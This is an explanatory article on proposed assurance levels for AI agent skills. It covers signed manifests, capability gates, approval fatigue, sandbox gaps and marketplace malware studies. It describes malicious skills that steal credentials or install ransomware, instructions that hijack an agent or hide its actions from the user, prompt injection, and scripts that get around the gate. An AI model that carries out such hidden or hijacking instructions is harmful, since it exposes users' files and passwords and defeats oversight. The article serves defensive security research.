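# Assurance levels for AI agent skills: what unverified, declared, tested and formally verified each guarantee

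## Agent skills, their manifests and the four assurance levels

An agent skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files, that an AI agent loads to do one kind of task, such as reviewing code or tracking a stock portfolio. The agent consists of a large language model and a runtime, the program that supplies the model with text and carries out its tool calls, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message. Many users get their skills from strangers on public marketplaces, and a loaded skill steers an agent that can access the user's files and passwords.

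In May 2026, Alfredo Metere of the California company Enclawed, LLC, proposed assurance levels as a way to decide how far a runtime should trust each skill. Every skill carries a manifest, a signed record of who vouches for it and which effects on the world it needs. The manifest also lists one of four levels: unverified, declared, tested or formal. Users are supposed to get fewer approval requests when there is evidence that a skill keeps to its listed effects.

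### What a skill is and whose privileges it uses

Anthropic introduced skills in its coding agent Claude Code in October 2025 and released the format as an open standard. Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, the coding agents of OpenAI and Google, read the same kind of package. The core of a skill is a file called SKILL.md, which has a short metadata header and a body of instructions in ordinary prose. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a code-review skill. Its header has a name, a description, two trigger phrases ("review code" and "security audit") and two permissions, to read files and to run shell commands. The body tells the agent to read every source file in a directory, run the bundled script `scripts/analyze.py` on each one, and write up the findings.

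A runtime loads a skill in stages. At first, the model's context contains only the metadata of each installed skill. When a task seems to match a skill, the runtime adds that skill's full instructions to the context. A script runs only if the model calls it while following those instructions. This allows thousands of skills to be installed on one machine without crowding the context.

*A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes skills from prompts and tools. A system prompt is in the context throughout. A tool is a single function with a fixed schema, which a developer can check before anyone calls it. A skill is a whole procedure loaded on demand, and the survey rates it as only partly verifiable before use.

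A skill is hard to verify because its instructions are written in prose. Its scripts can be checked with ordinary program analysis, but its instructions work through the model, which may turn the same sentence into different tool calls on different days. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) treats scripts and prose as separate surfaces that need different kinds of checking. The prose surface is larger, since 88.5% of the skills that Liu, Wang and colleagues analysed had no scripts. Of the 632 vulnerabilities that *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) labelled in malicious skills, 532 were in SKILL.md files.

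Either way, the skill acts with the user's privileges. Its scripts run on the user's own machine, inside a program the user started, so the operating system lets them do whatever the user's account may do. (With the Model Context Protocol, an older standard for connecting models to outside tools, the tool's code usually runs on a server that someone else administers.) Installing a skill typically grants all this access at once. In December 2025, Cato CTRL, a security group, demonstrated a "GIF Creator" skill, advertised as an image converter, that silently downloaded and ran the MedusaLocker ransomware. One approval from the user had covered reading and writing files, fetching code and opening network connections.

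### How many published skills are dangerous

Two early counts recur throughout the literature, and they differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

For *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu and colleagues crawled two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, in December 2025 and collected 42,447 skills. They removed duplicates, near-empty files, non-English skills and skills whose repositories were no longer available, which left 31,132. Pattern matching and a set of text classifiers flagged 12,847 candidates. A language model then checked each candidate and classified 8,126 as vulnerable, or 26.1% of the skills analysed. Liu's team estimated that the true rate was between 23% and 30%. Some later papers apply the 26.1% rate to all 42,447 skills, including Bhardwaj's *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026). *SkillProbe* (2026) correctly applies it to the 31,132.

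The study uses "vulnerable" to cover deliberate malware, careless code and patterns that are merely dangerous, and its method could not reliably tell them apart. The term includes scripts that install a software library without specifying a fixed version. It also includes legitimate penetration-testing tools, and excluding the security category lowers the rate to 24.8%. The team found high-severity patterns, which it read as a strong hint of bad intent, in 5.2% of skills.

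The smaller count comes from *Do Not Mention This to the User*, for which Liu and colleagues returned to the same two sites in January 2026, when the sites held 98,380 skills between them, and looked only for malware. Static pattern matching flagged 4,287 suspects. The team ran each one in an isolated container for up to 60 seconds, with fake credentials as bait. Two reviewers then checked by hand the 762 that set off at least one alarm and confirmed 157 malicious skills, 0.16% of the total. That figure is a lower bound, because the team rechecked 413 unconfirmed suspects and found that 1.9% were real attacks that needed several sessions to unfold, which would come to about 80 more across all unconfirmed suspects. Another 93.2% had dormant triggers that never fired within the minute. Since the two studies crawled the same sites a month apart, most of the gap between 26.1% and 0.16% must come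 from what each study counted and the standard of proof it used.

The results were far worse for ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that people run on their own machines. The security vendor Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills listed there and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The documentation for these skills had a "Prerequisites" section with instructions to download a helper program or paste a script into the terminal before the skill would work. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that on macOS the campaign used these steps to install Atomic Stealer, which steals stored passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

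Checking tool calls doesn't stop that trick. If the user pastes the command into a terminal, the agent makes no call for the runtime to block, so somebody has to read the skill first to catch it.

Koi's first audit put the share of malicious skills at 11.9%. By 16 February it had found 824 among more than 10,700 skills, or under 8%. Bhardwaj reports that the security team Antiy CERT counted 1,184 malicious packages in the marketplace's historical repository. *SKILLLITE* (September 2026) cites a Cisco figure of over 800 malicious skills, "roughly 20% of the registry". That share would imply a registry of about 4,000 skills, less than half the size Koi measured in mid-February.

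Campaigns drive the spread in these rates, so a rate measured during one is unlikely to predict the next month's. Excluding ClawHavoc, Koi's first audit found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, about 0.24%. That is close to the 0.16% on the other two sites, where a single actor was behind 54.1% of the confirmed cases. Counts from June 2026 fit this pattern. *MalSkillBench* (2026) gathered 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories and traced most of them to a few large campaigns. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) confirmed 131, of which 82 paired a harmless cover story with a covert payload.

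Neither a base rate nor a skill's name can establish whether a particular skill is safe. One of the 157, `math-calculator`, opened a remote shell for its attacker. One defence is to require human approval for every action that the runtime cannot undo. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, accepts this as the right default for a skill nobody has examined, but argues that it breaks down at scale because operators under load approve every prompt. He offers no measurements for that claim, though consent fatigue is an old complaint about permission prompts. He proposes examining the skill once, before the agent starts, and letting the runtime ask for approval less often afterwards.

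### The manifest and its capabilities

Metere defines a skill as a triple, (*M*, content, *σ*). *M* is the manifest, the content is SKILL.md with the scripts it refers to, and *σ* is a digital signature over the exact bytes of both, so that any later change to either breaks the signature. The manifest has five mandatory fields:

- `label`, a secrecy classification taken from the Bell–LaPadula model, a 1970s scheme for protecting military secrets. It has a rank, a set of compartments and a set of release caveats. When two labelled items combine, the result takes the higher rank, the compartments of both, and only the caveats they share.
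- `caps`, the declared set: every capability the skill needs, where a capability is a named kind of effect on the world.
- `signer`, which points to a key in the trust root, the operator's list of accepted signers.
- `version`, a number that only goes up. A runtime that has seen version 5 rejects version 4, even with a genuine signature on it, so an attacker cannot bring back an old release with a known hole.
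- `verification`, the assurance level. (Metere's own term is "verification level".)

A skill's assurance level describes the evidence about its behaviour. It is separate from the label, which indicates how secret the material is, so a skill with the highest secrecy label can still be unverified.

The runtime checks the manifest at startup, before it reads any outside input, and aborts the load at the first failure. Among other things, it confirms that the signer is authorized to sign at that secrecy rank and to attest that assurance level. A skill with only a valid signature remains unverified, because the signature proves that some keyholder endorsed those bytes but gives no evidence about what the skill does when it runs. Metere compares such a skill to a code-signed program, which can still be malware.

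Entries in the declared set come from a fixed vocabulary of nine:

| Capability | Effect |
|---|---|
| `net.egress(host)` | contact a network host |
| `fs.read(path)` | read files under a path |
| `fs.write.rev(path)` | write in a way the runtime can roll back |
| `fs.write.irrev(path)` | delete, overwrite or truncate |
| `tool.invoke(name)` | call a named tool registered with the runtime |
| `spawn.proc(cmd)` | start an external process |
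| `publish(channel, …)` | post to an external channel |
| `pay(token, amount)` | transfer money or another fungible asset |
| `mutate.schema(target)` | change the structure of a database or configuration |

Metere means this as a minimum. A runtime may add entries under a new schema version, and it refuses to load a manifest with an entry it does not recognise. The arguments in brackets matter as much as the names. A skill that declares `fs.read` on the root of the disk, instead of on one project folder, requests access to nearly everything, and its manifest would still be accurate. Metere accepts such over-declaration in a companion paper because an operator can see it and later compare it with what the skill used.

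The two file-write entries differ in whether the effect is reversible, and the rest of the design depends on this distinction. An effect is reversible if the runtime can restore the earlier state from a recent snapshot without anyone else's help. Examples are a file write held in memory until confirmation and a database transaction with rollback. Otherwise the effect is irreversible, as with an email, a public post, a blockchain payment, or the deletion of a file on a remote store outside the runtime's control.

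A write's class depends on the path it takes through the runtime. It is reversible if the runtime routes it through its transaction buffer, an undo buffer that holds the change and then either commits or discards it, and irreversible if it bypasses the buffer, even when the write and the file are the same. Metere chose this rule because ordinary file systems do not expose enough information to classify a write from outside, whereas the runtime can always determine which path it used. The drawback is that the tag applies only to a particular runtime. If a skill moves to a runtime with a smaller buffer, or none, calls that used to run without approval may now need it.

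### Three attackers

The scheme's threat model includes three attackers. One is a malicious publisher, who puts a skill on a registry and waits for an operator's runtime to fetch it. ClawHavoc was an attack of this kind.

Another attack, prompt injection, leaves the skill unchanged. A user has a legitimate skill for summarising documents, and the attacker plants instructions in a document, which the model reads and may follow. Evidence about the skill does not remove this risk, because the hostile text is not part of the skill. The declared set can still limit what a hijacked agent reaches, which is a good reason to keep that set small.

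The remaining attacker is the agent itself, which may write a new skill, register it and start using it, either through its own error or because hostile input prompted it. Metere grants that the agent isn't malicious in the usual sense, but a runtime cannot distinguish it from a malicious actor. His solution is to freeze the set of loaded skills, their contents and their levels for the whole session.

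He leaves out attacks on the model's weights and attackers who have stolen the operator's signing key, compromised the runtime or gained access to the storage of its audit log.

### The four levels

| Level | Evidence required | Who vouches | What the runtime then allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | Nobody; a signature shows origin only | Reversible calls run through the undo buffer. Every irreversible call needs approval, whether or not the manifest lists it |
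| Declared | A signer examines the content and attests that its effects stay within the declared set | A signer in the trust root, on professional reputation | Irreversible calls within the declared set run without a human prompt, and the runtime logs them |
| Tested | The declaration, plus trial runs among destructive agents in which the changes to the test files match the log | A signer with authority for this level, such as the operator's test pipeline | As for declared, but the runtime also compares changes with the log during the session and aborts on a mismatch |
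| Formal | A machine-checkable proof that the skill's behaviour stays within the declared set | An authorised signer, with an attestation from the proof tool | As for tested |

Most of the reduction in human prompts comes at the declared level, where one signer's considered opinion is enough to end them for every irreversible call the manifest lists, including any payments. Testing and formal verification take far more work and give better grounds for letting the same calls run without prompts. No skill had reached the formal level when Metere proposed it. On 18 May 2026 he called it aspirational and kept it so that the manifest format would not need to change later. His companion paper, dated eight days later, sets out methods for producing the proof.

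Metere prefers four fixed levels to a continuous trust score computed by the runtime. He argues that a continuous score would let an agent raise its score gradually through argument, while a fixed level requires a single decision that an auditor can inspect and an operator can revoke in one step. The point about inspection and revocation is persuasive, but the one about gradual increases is weaker, since his own rules forbid any change of level during a session and an agent would be equally unable to change a numerical score fixed at startup. Bhardwaj's SkillFortify framework does use a score, based on provenance, behaviour, community signals and history.

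The scheme is a proposal in a single-author preprint, and no standards body backs it. The author's company has the same name as the reference implementation, enclawed, an open-source fork of OpenClaw with stricter controls. Metere (2026), in *enclawed*, lists 356 tests for that code and states that it is not a compliance certification. The scheme's test results are his own, and *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* reports no adopters or independent trials. He expects OpenClaw to reject constraints like these because mandatory signatures and closed defaults would break what its users already run. OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub, does not require publishers to provide a signature or a list of capabilities, so an operator who wants to assign a level to a ClawHub skill has to write the manifest, examine the skill and provide the signature.

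## How a level becomes permission, and what an unverified skill may do

An assurance level takes effect at two points. At startup, the runtime checks whether the skill may load and whether its signer was authorized to claim the level. During the session, the capability gate, which stands between the model and its tools, uses the level to determine which calls need approval.

### Loading a skill

The operator first fills the trust root, the list of accepted signers. Each entry holds a key identifier, a public key and the highest secrecy label that signer may sign. The operator then locks the list, and any later attempt to change it raises an error. Metere requires the list to be locked before the runtime reads anything from outside, so that no skill, web page or model output can add a signer.

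Each skill then goes through seven steps, in this order:

1. The runtime parses the manifest. It rejects unknown fields, missing mandatory fields and key names that can corrupt JavaScript objects (an attack called prototype pollution).
2. It looks up the signer in the trust root and rejects the skill if the signer is not there.
3. It verifies the signature with that signer's public key, over the exact bytes of the manifest and the content.
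4. It checks that the skill's secrecy label is within the signer's maximum.
5. It checks that the label is within the clearance of the person running the agent.
6. It checks that the assurance level is no higher than the signer may attest. A signer who claims the tested level must hold authority for it, and the formal level also requires an attestation from the proof tool.
7. It registers the declared capabilities with the gate, tagged with the level.

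A failed load leaves a record in the audit log.

Step 6 matters most for assurance, and Metere specifies it loosely. Entries in the trust root have a field for the highest secrecy label but none for the highest level, so implementers must decide where the runtime finds it. It is also unclear what should happen when a skill has no level. The field is mandatory, so step 1 should stop the load, but step 6 treats the skill as unverified. Both problems are easy to fix, but two runtimes could fix them differently and give the same skill different permissions.

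Step 2 stops unsigned skills from loading, so an unverified skill is one that somebody on the operator's list has signed without vouching for its behaviour. For a skill from a public marketplace, the signer will often be the operator.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves who endorsed a skill's exact bytes. The level is one of the signed fields, so the signature also shows that the signer claimed it, but not that the claim is true. The signature is equally valid whether the signer skimmed the skill or spent a day on it. The runtime reads the level from the manifest and checks that the signer was entitled to claim it, but doesn't repeat the review or the trial runs.

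More elaborate credentials have the same limit. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which distributors issue each skill as a signed credential tied to one agent's identity. Other agents would check who issued the credential, whether it is current and belongs to the agent presenting it, and whether its permissions fit that agent's own. These checks would stop an agent from advertising a skill it doesn't hold, but they wouldn't reveal whether the skill copies passwords.

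### The gate's rules and the life of one call

To act, the model emits a tool call with an operation, its arguments and a reason. The gate looks up which capability the call needs and whether the runtime can undo the effect. Reversible calls run through the undo buffer at every level. For irreversible calls, the skill's level determines the rule, which nobody can adjust for a single call. An unverified skill needs approval each time. From the declared level up, a call runs without prompting a human if the declared set contains both its capability and its target.

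Metere gives two answers about calls outside the declared set. In his list of goals and his section on capabilities, the gate refuses them outright. In his rules for the levels, an irreversible call outside the set goes through the normal approval process, where a human may allow it. Refusal would make the declared set a hard limit on what the skill can do through the gate, whereas under the approval process the set limits only what the skill can do without asking, and an inattentive user can still approve the call. He probably intends the approval process, since his rule for unverified skills requires approval "regardless of whether the manifest declares the capability or not", which would be pointless if the gate refused all undeclared calls.

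An email makes the process concrete. Suppose a skill compiles a sales report and sends it to a team, and its manifest lists `publish(email, team@example.com)`. (Metere's vocabulary has no entry for email, and `publish` comes closest.) Sending an email is irreversible, so the call passes through four states:

1. **Request.** The model emits the call, and the runtime writes a request record to the audit log.
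2. **Decision.** The runtime asks a broker, a component the operator chose at deployment, to approve or deny the call. It logs the answer with the broker's identity.
3. **Execution.** If the broker approves, the runtime sends the email and logs a success. If the mail server rejects the message, it logs an error instead.
4. **Audit.** All the records carry the same request number, so a reviewer can later reconstruct the call from start to finish.

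The call goes through these states at every level, but the level changes how the decision is made. The table shows this for a skill that sends 50 such emails to its declared address.

| Level | Decision on each email | Human prompts | Check during the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | A human approves or denies it | 50 | None |
| Declared | The broker approves automatically | 0 | None |
| Tested | The broker approves automatically | 0 | The runtime compares log and changes, and aborts on a mismatch |
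| Formal | The broker approves automatically | 0 | As for tested |

The session check can prevent the next email, but it cannot recall one that has gone out.

The count of 50 prompts in the top row applies only if the broker is a person. Metere suggests four kinds of broker. One denies everything, one applies a written policy that the model cannot reach, one asks a human and treats silence as refusal, and one forwards the request to a remote service. He forbids any switch that disables the gate, but a remote service that always approves would have nearly the same effect. In some of his trial runs, he used a broker that approved every irreversible call. Whether a human is ever asked to approve an unverified skill's calls depends on which broker the operator chooses.

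### One signer's word removes the prompts

In the email example, one signer's judgement removes all 50 prompts. The largest relaxation in the scheme therefore requires only its weakest evidence, and an operator who mainly wants fewer interruptions has no reason to run trials or obtain a proof.

In Metere's defence, the operator chooses every signer on the list and can withhold from most of them the authority to attest the declared level. But the rule for each level is the same for every capability, so the scheme cannot accept a signer's word for a skill that posts to a chat channel and require trial runs for one that makes payments. A graded rule of that kind would match the evidence better. Without one, the scheme relies heavily on signers listing capabilities accurately.

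Existing products already remove prompts on weaker grounds. The Agent Skills specification has an experimental `allowed-tools` field, which lists the tools a skill requests to use without a prompt. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 36 agent systems and describes how two of them treat the field. In Claude Code's documented example, a skill for committing code lists three `git` commands, which run without a prompt for that turn only, if the host's policy allows it. GitHub Copilot CLI's documentation describes an image-conversion skill that can pre-approve `shell`. The skill needs only one conversion script, but approving `shell` also allows other commands. Whoever accepts the skill has to judge that request, whereas in Metere's scheme a signer from the operator's list would at least have to examine it.

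### What protects the user from an unverified skill

Every skill is unverified by default until somebody examines it. An unverified skill can write files without approval if the writes go through the undo buffer. Reading a file changes nothing, so by Metere's definition it is reversible too. An unverified skill can therefore bring a confidential document into the model's context without approval. The runtime's general defences, such as a list of permitted network hosts, apply to skills at every level. The only protection specific to unverified skills is that somebody reviews each irreversible call and refuses the bad ones.

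Metere claimed without data that people under load stop looking. Several groups have since published data, and it mostly supports him.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest experiment. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a prepared environment with none of their own code at stake, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing these prompts with an automated check. Even with those reservations, 13.6% is too low for the prompts to count as an adequate safeguard.

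Fatigue explains only part of that failure. The refusal rate fell by more than two-thirds over a long session, but more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts. Reducing the number of prompts might bring the refusal rate back to 17%, which would still be poor protection.

Data from real use is harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of those prompts are probably harmless and deserve approval. A more informative comparison is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the prompts. Metere's runtime would offer no such mode, so users who rely on it would have to click through every request.

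Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who knew of none (43%). This association held after Wu's team adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These are self-reports from volunteers, but people seldom exaggerate their own carelessness, so the true rates may be higher.

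*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that 13 of 16 participants in its pre-screening used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts, and only 3 read prompts carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect fatigue. An operator who promoted a skill to declared because users had always approved its calls would be making that mistake.

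People do better in some conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who judged each action separately approved 40.3% of those 7, a far better result than Anthropic's testers achieved. Yan's participants had practised on examples, read descriptions of everyday actions such as spending or deleting, and faced only 18 prompts. Any of these could explain the difference.

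Metere's scheme works best if people pay closer attention to the prompts that remain, but Yan found no sign of that in the same study. Another group set standing rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the people who judged every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the overreach when prompted. The result does not prove that fewer prompts make people careless, because the two groups differed in more than the number of prompts.

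Anthropic has responded by taking the human out of most decisions. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans have run in auto mode by default. A classifier reviews each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands and missed 116. In Metere's terms, the classifier is a broker, and on these figures it is a better one than a tired user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

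### Verifying a skill and enforcing its limits

A human or a classifier can judge only what the gate passes on, and the gate receives only tool calls. Suppose the sales-report skill sends its email from a bundled script instead of calling an email tool. The gate then receives a single call, to start `python3 scripts/report.py`. Once running, the script can open files and network connections through the operating system without going back through the gate. The manifest may list one project folder and one email address, but that doesn't stop the script from reading the user's SSH keys or emailing a stranger. An unverified skill would probably trigger one prompt, for starting the script, and none for the emails.

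*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt did not show what the command would do. One prompt showed only `python3 setup.py`, and approving it authorised whatever code the script contained. In 80 of the 290 reports, including some of those 31, users had set the agent to approve everything automatically.

Verification protects against a script that opens the SSH folder only if the signer notices this when reading the script before it loads, because the gate won't catch it later. A sandbox, which uses the operating system to restrict what a process can reach, blocks the access whether or not anybody noticed the code. The declared set limits what a script can do only if something like a sandbox enforces it, and none of the twelve guidelines in Metere's runtime profile requires one.

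Claude Code has such a sandbox, but users have to turn it on. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, the sandbox covers shell commands and every process they start, so it would contain a skill's script launched from the shell. It doesn't cover the built-in file tools, which have their own permission rules, or Model Context Protocol servers, which run unconstrained on the user's machine. To put all of these inside one boundary, a user has to run the whole program in a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox package that is still in beta.

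The shell sandbox also leaves a lot open by default. An earlier documentation page, Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, describes these defaults:

- A sandboxed command can write only inside the current working directory, but it can read the entire computer except for certain denied directories.
- It can contact only approved domains. The filter relies on the hostname the program supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so a program may be able to disguise its real destination.
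- If the sandbox cannot start, perhaps because a required package is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the command without it. An administrator can change this to a hard failure.

These limits come from the settings of the user, project or organisation, so a skill that declares one folder gets the same sandbox as a skill that declares the whole disk. To enforce what each skill declares, the runtime would have to build a separate sandbox from each manifest. Xia and colleagues describe a research design by Shen and colleagues that partly does this. At load time, it compares the skill with audited registry records and limits its permissions to those that the manifest lists and the user is allowed to grant.

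Other products combine the same parts. Yan describes OpenAI's Codex as having approval modes, fixed policies and an operating-system sandbox. An agent can often reach the same file in more than one way, and the controls don't always cover every route. Guidance from the University of Vermont warns Claude Code users that a control on the file tools does not automatically cover the shell. When Xia and colleagues applied their own design to LangChain's Deep Agents and Nous Research's Hermes Agent, their checks exposed a shell route outside the rules for file tools. A manifest entry such as `fs.read(path)` reliably limits access only if the controls cover every route.

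Sandboxing also challenges Metere's claim that verification is the only way to stop asking a human. Anthropic reports that letting sandboxed commands run automatically cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, a figure cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). This reduction didn't require anyone to examine a skill, but it does depend on a correctly configured boundary. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure each new capability.

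A sandbox also does little to prevent misuse of email. The sales-report script needs to reach a mail server, and once the user has approved that host, the sandbox cannot distinguish the weekly report from a stolen customer list sent through the same server. For effects like these, the user depends on whoever examined the script before it ran.

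## The declared level: how closely manifests match behaviour

At the declared level, a trusted signer examines a skill and vouches for its declared set, but Metere doesn't define what the examination must involve. A signer who reads every script line by line and one who runs a scanner and accepts its result could both write the same word in the manifest.

### What the signer attests

Other review schemes are more specific. NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* lists questions that a reviewer must be able to answer before approving a skill:

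- Does the description match what the executable files do?
- Are the permissions limited to what the skill needs?
- Does the file header declare the skill's network, shell, file and environment access, and does the stated use case justify it?

The skill also needs a scan report and a "skill card" that names its owner, risks and limits. If any answer is unclear, NVIDIA considers the skill unready for broad deployment.

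A signer could use the same questions for Metere's declared level, but nobody could tell from the manifest, because it has no field for the method of review. The signer can't add one, since the runtime rejects any manifest with unknown fields. An operator who wants to know how thorough the review was has to keep that record somewhere else.

Metere's paper is also inconsistent about what the declared level requires. The introduction says that before a skill can rise above unverified, every verification procedure, including review, must show that it passes his biconditional criterion. Under this criterion, every observed change must have a matching approved-and-executed log record, and every such record must have a matching change. His definition of the declared level omits this test and requires only the attestation. If the introduction were binding, a declared skill would need trial runs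 and would hardly differ from a tested one, so he probably intends the definition to apply.

A careful signer can also attest more about a skill's scripts than about its prose instructions, because the effects of the instructions depend on the model that follows them. For a skill without scripts, the attestation is partly a prediction of how a model will behave, and the operator may later replace that model.

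### Declared and actual capabilities

Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, give the gap between claim and behaviour an exact definition. The three work at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, and they call their method BIV. For each skill, *D* is the set of capabilities it declares and *A* is the set that its code and instructions actually contain. Two errors are possible:

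- **Under-declaration** is *A* minus *D*: capabilities that the skill has but doesn't declare. (The paper's term is under-specification.)
- **Over-declaration** is *D* minus *A*: capabilities that the skill declares but doesn't have.

Suppose the sales-report skill from the previous section has a manifest with both errors. In Metere's vocabulary, the sets might be:

| Set | Members |
|---|---|
| *D* | `fs.read(sales/)`, `publish(email, team@example.com)`, `pay(USD, 500)` |
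| *A* | `fs.read(sales/)`, `publish(email, team@example.com)`, `spawn.proc(python3 scripts/report.py)`, `fs.read(~/.ssh)` |
| *A* minus *D* | `spawn.proc(python3 scripts/report.py)`, `fs.read(~/.ssh)` |
| *D* minus *A* | `pay(USD, 500)` |

The two undeclared capabilities break the signer's promise that *A* is a subset of *D*. They are not equally serious, although a plain count of deviations gives them equal weight. The author probably forgot to list the script, which the skill needs for its ordinary work, but producing a sales report does not require SSH keys.

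### How BIV builds the two sets

BIV divides each skill into metadata, code and instructions based on content instead of file boundaries. An order such as "always invoke this skill" therefore counts as an instruction even in the metadata header.

*D* comes from the metadata. A parser reads the structured fields in the header and in files such as `tool.json`, and a language model extracts the claimed capabilities from the prose descriptions.

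BIV derives *A* from the code and instructions. For Python, it traces data across functions from a source, such as an environment variable, to a destination, such as a network request. For JavaScript, TypeScript and shell scripts, it uses simpler pattern matching on one file at a time, so it misses a credential that one file reads and another sends. It uses a language model to read the instructions.

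Three filters limit fabricated claims in the language model's output. They discard output that just repeats the list of capabilities, claims without a matching quotation from the skill, and high-risk claims without relevant keywords nearby. The quotation filter removed 5.7% of the model's claims, including some that were correct but misquoted.

BIV expresses both sets in a taxonomy of 29 capabilities:

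| Category | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Network | outbound HTTP, outbound socket, inbound connection, download and execute |
| Filesystem | read project, sensitive or home files; write; write sensitive files; enumerate; delete |
| Process execution | start a process, start one through a shell, evaluate code, evaluate code dynamically |
| Environment | read specific, bulk or sensitive environment variables |
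| Encoding | base64, cryptography, compression |
| Credential | read, create or transmit a credential |
| Instruction-level | override instructions, conceal, hijack the agent's identity, execute silently, instruct the agent to exfiltrate data |

None of Metere's nine capabilities corresponds to the last category, because an instruction to hide something from the user isn't itself an effect on the world. Wu and colleagues describe a real skill, presented as a messaging integration, whose metadata file contained instructions for the agent to use the skill for all user questions and route every interaction through a background script. A manifest could accurately list that script and the server it contacted but omit that the skill had taken over the agent.

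Metere's vocabulary specifies targets more precisely than BIV's. BIV distinguishes project files from sensitive ones, but it treats outbound HTTP as a single capability regardless of the host. If a skill declares access to its vendor's server but sends data to an attacker's, BIV finds no deviation. The same skill would violate a manifest that lists `net.egress` with the vendor's address.

### What BIV found on the OpenClaw registry

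The team crawled the OpenClaw registry in early 2026 and analysed 49,943 skills. BIV found 250,706 deviations, about five per skill. Of these, 135,187 were under-declarations and 115,519 were over-declarations.

The paper's headline figure is that 80.0% of skills deviate. For this figure, the team counted skills by name and included only deviations that its clustering step could group. Counting every skill separately and including the ungrouped deviations raised the share to 91.0%.

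Neither figure is a failure rate for Metere's declared level, because no signer had examined these skills or vouched for a declared set. *D* was whatever the author had written in the metadata and descriptions, and both percentages include skills that only over-declare. The figures do show that an operator cannot get a reliable declared set by copying the author's description into a manifest, so somebody has to work out *A* from the content.

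The most common undeclared capabilities were routine. Filesystem access, process execution and credentials made up 60.7% of the under-declarations that the clustering step could group. The team suspects that many over-declarations come from copied templates that list permissions the skill never uses.

### Carelessness and malice

Wu and colleagues also classified 163,754 of the deviations by probable cause. Fifteen fixed rules classified 45.9% of the clustered deviations, and Claude Opus 4.6 classified the rest using each skill's full list of deviations. Overall, they attributed 81.1% to developer oversight and 18.9% to adversarial intent. Documentation errors accounted for 38.2% of the total. Credential theft was the largest adversarial category, at 8.2%.

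This split pools over- and under-declarations, so it probably understates the share of under-declarations that are adversarial. Declared but unused permissions nearly always count as oversight, and most of the adversarial labels fall on under-declarations. If all of the roughly 31,000 did, they would cover about 31% of the 99,202 under-declarations in the clusters.

Some of the rules have the opposite effect. One labels a credential capability combined with outbound network access as credential theft. An ordinary client for a paid service also fits that description, because it reads the user's key and sends it to the service. BIV doesn't record where data goes, so it cannot separate the two cases by destination. Another rule labels any instruction-level capability as hijacking, which largely determines the paper's highlighted result that 96% of the undeclared instruction-level capabilities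 are adversarial.

The adversarial share was 56% for credentials, 37% for network access, 12% for process execution and 10% for the filesystem. Even allowing for the rules, a signer with limited time can use these figures to decide to look closely at undeclared uses of credentials first, since an undeclared file read is usually boilerplate.

BIV predicts that 8.8% of the skills in the registry are malicious and that 5.0% carry a multi-stage attack, such as reading a secret and then sending it out. These predictions are based only on the skills' files, and the team did not confirm them by running the skills.

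Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* summary recommends checking any skill's behaviour before installing it. Unit 42 is the threat research group of a company that sells protection against such threats. Its two tests conflict, because a skill whose actual capabilities all fall within its declared ones passes the first but fails the second if it declares a permission it never uses. Metere's declared level requires only the first test.

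### How accurate BIV is

In one of the team's two checks on the extracted capabilities, two language models that had not done the extraction judged 167 capability decisions from 69 skills. They upheld 61.1% of BIV's claims when the team pooled their votes, and 76.6% when one supporting vote was enough. The two judges agreed on only 68.9% of decisions. With the extraction model included on the panel, the team estimates that BIV found 65–70% of the capabilities present.

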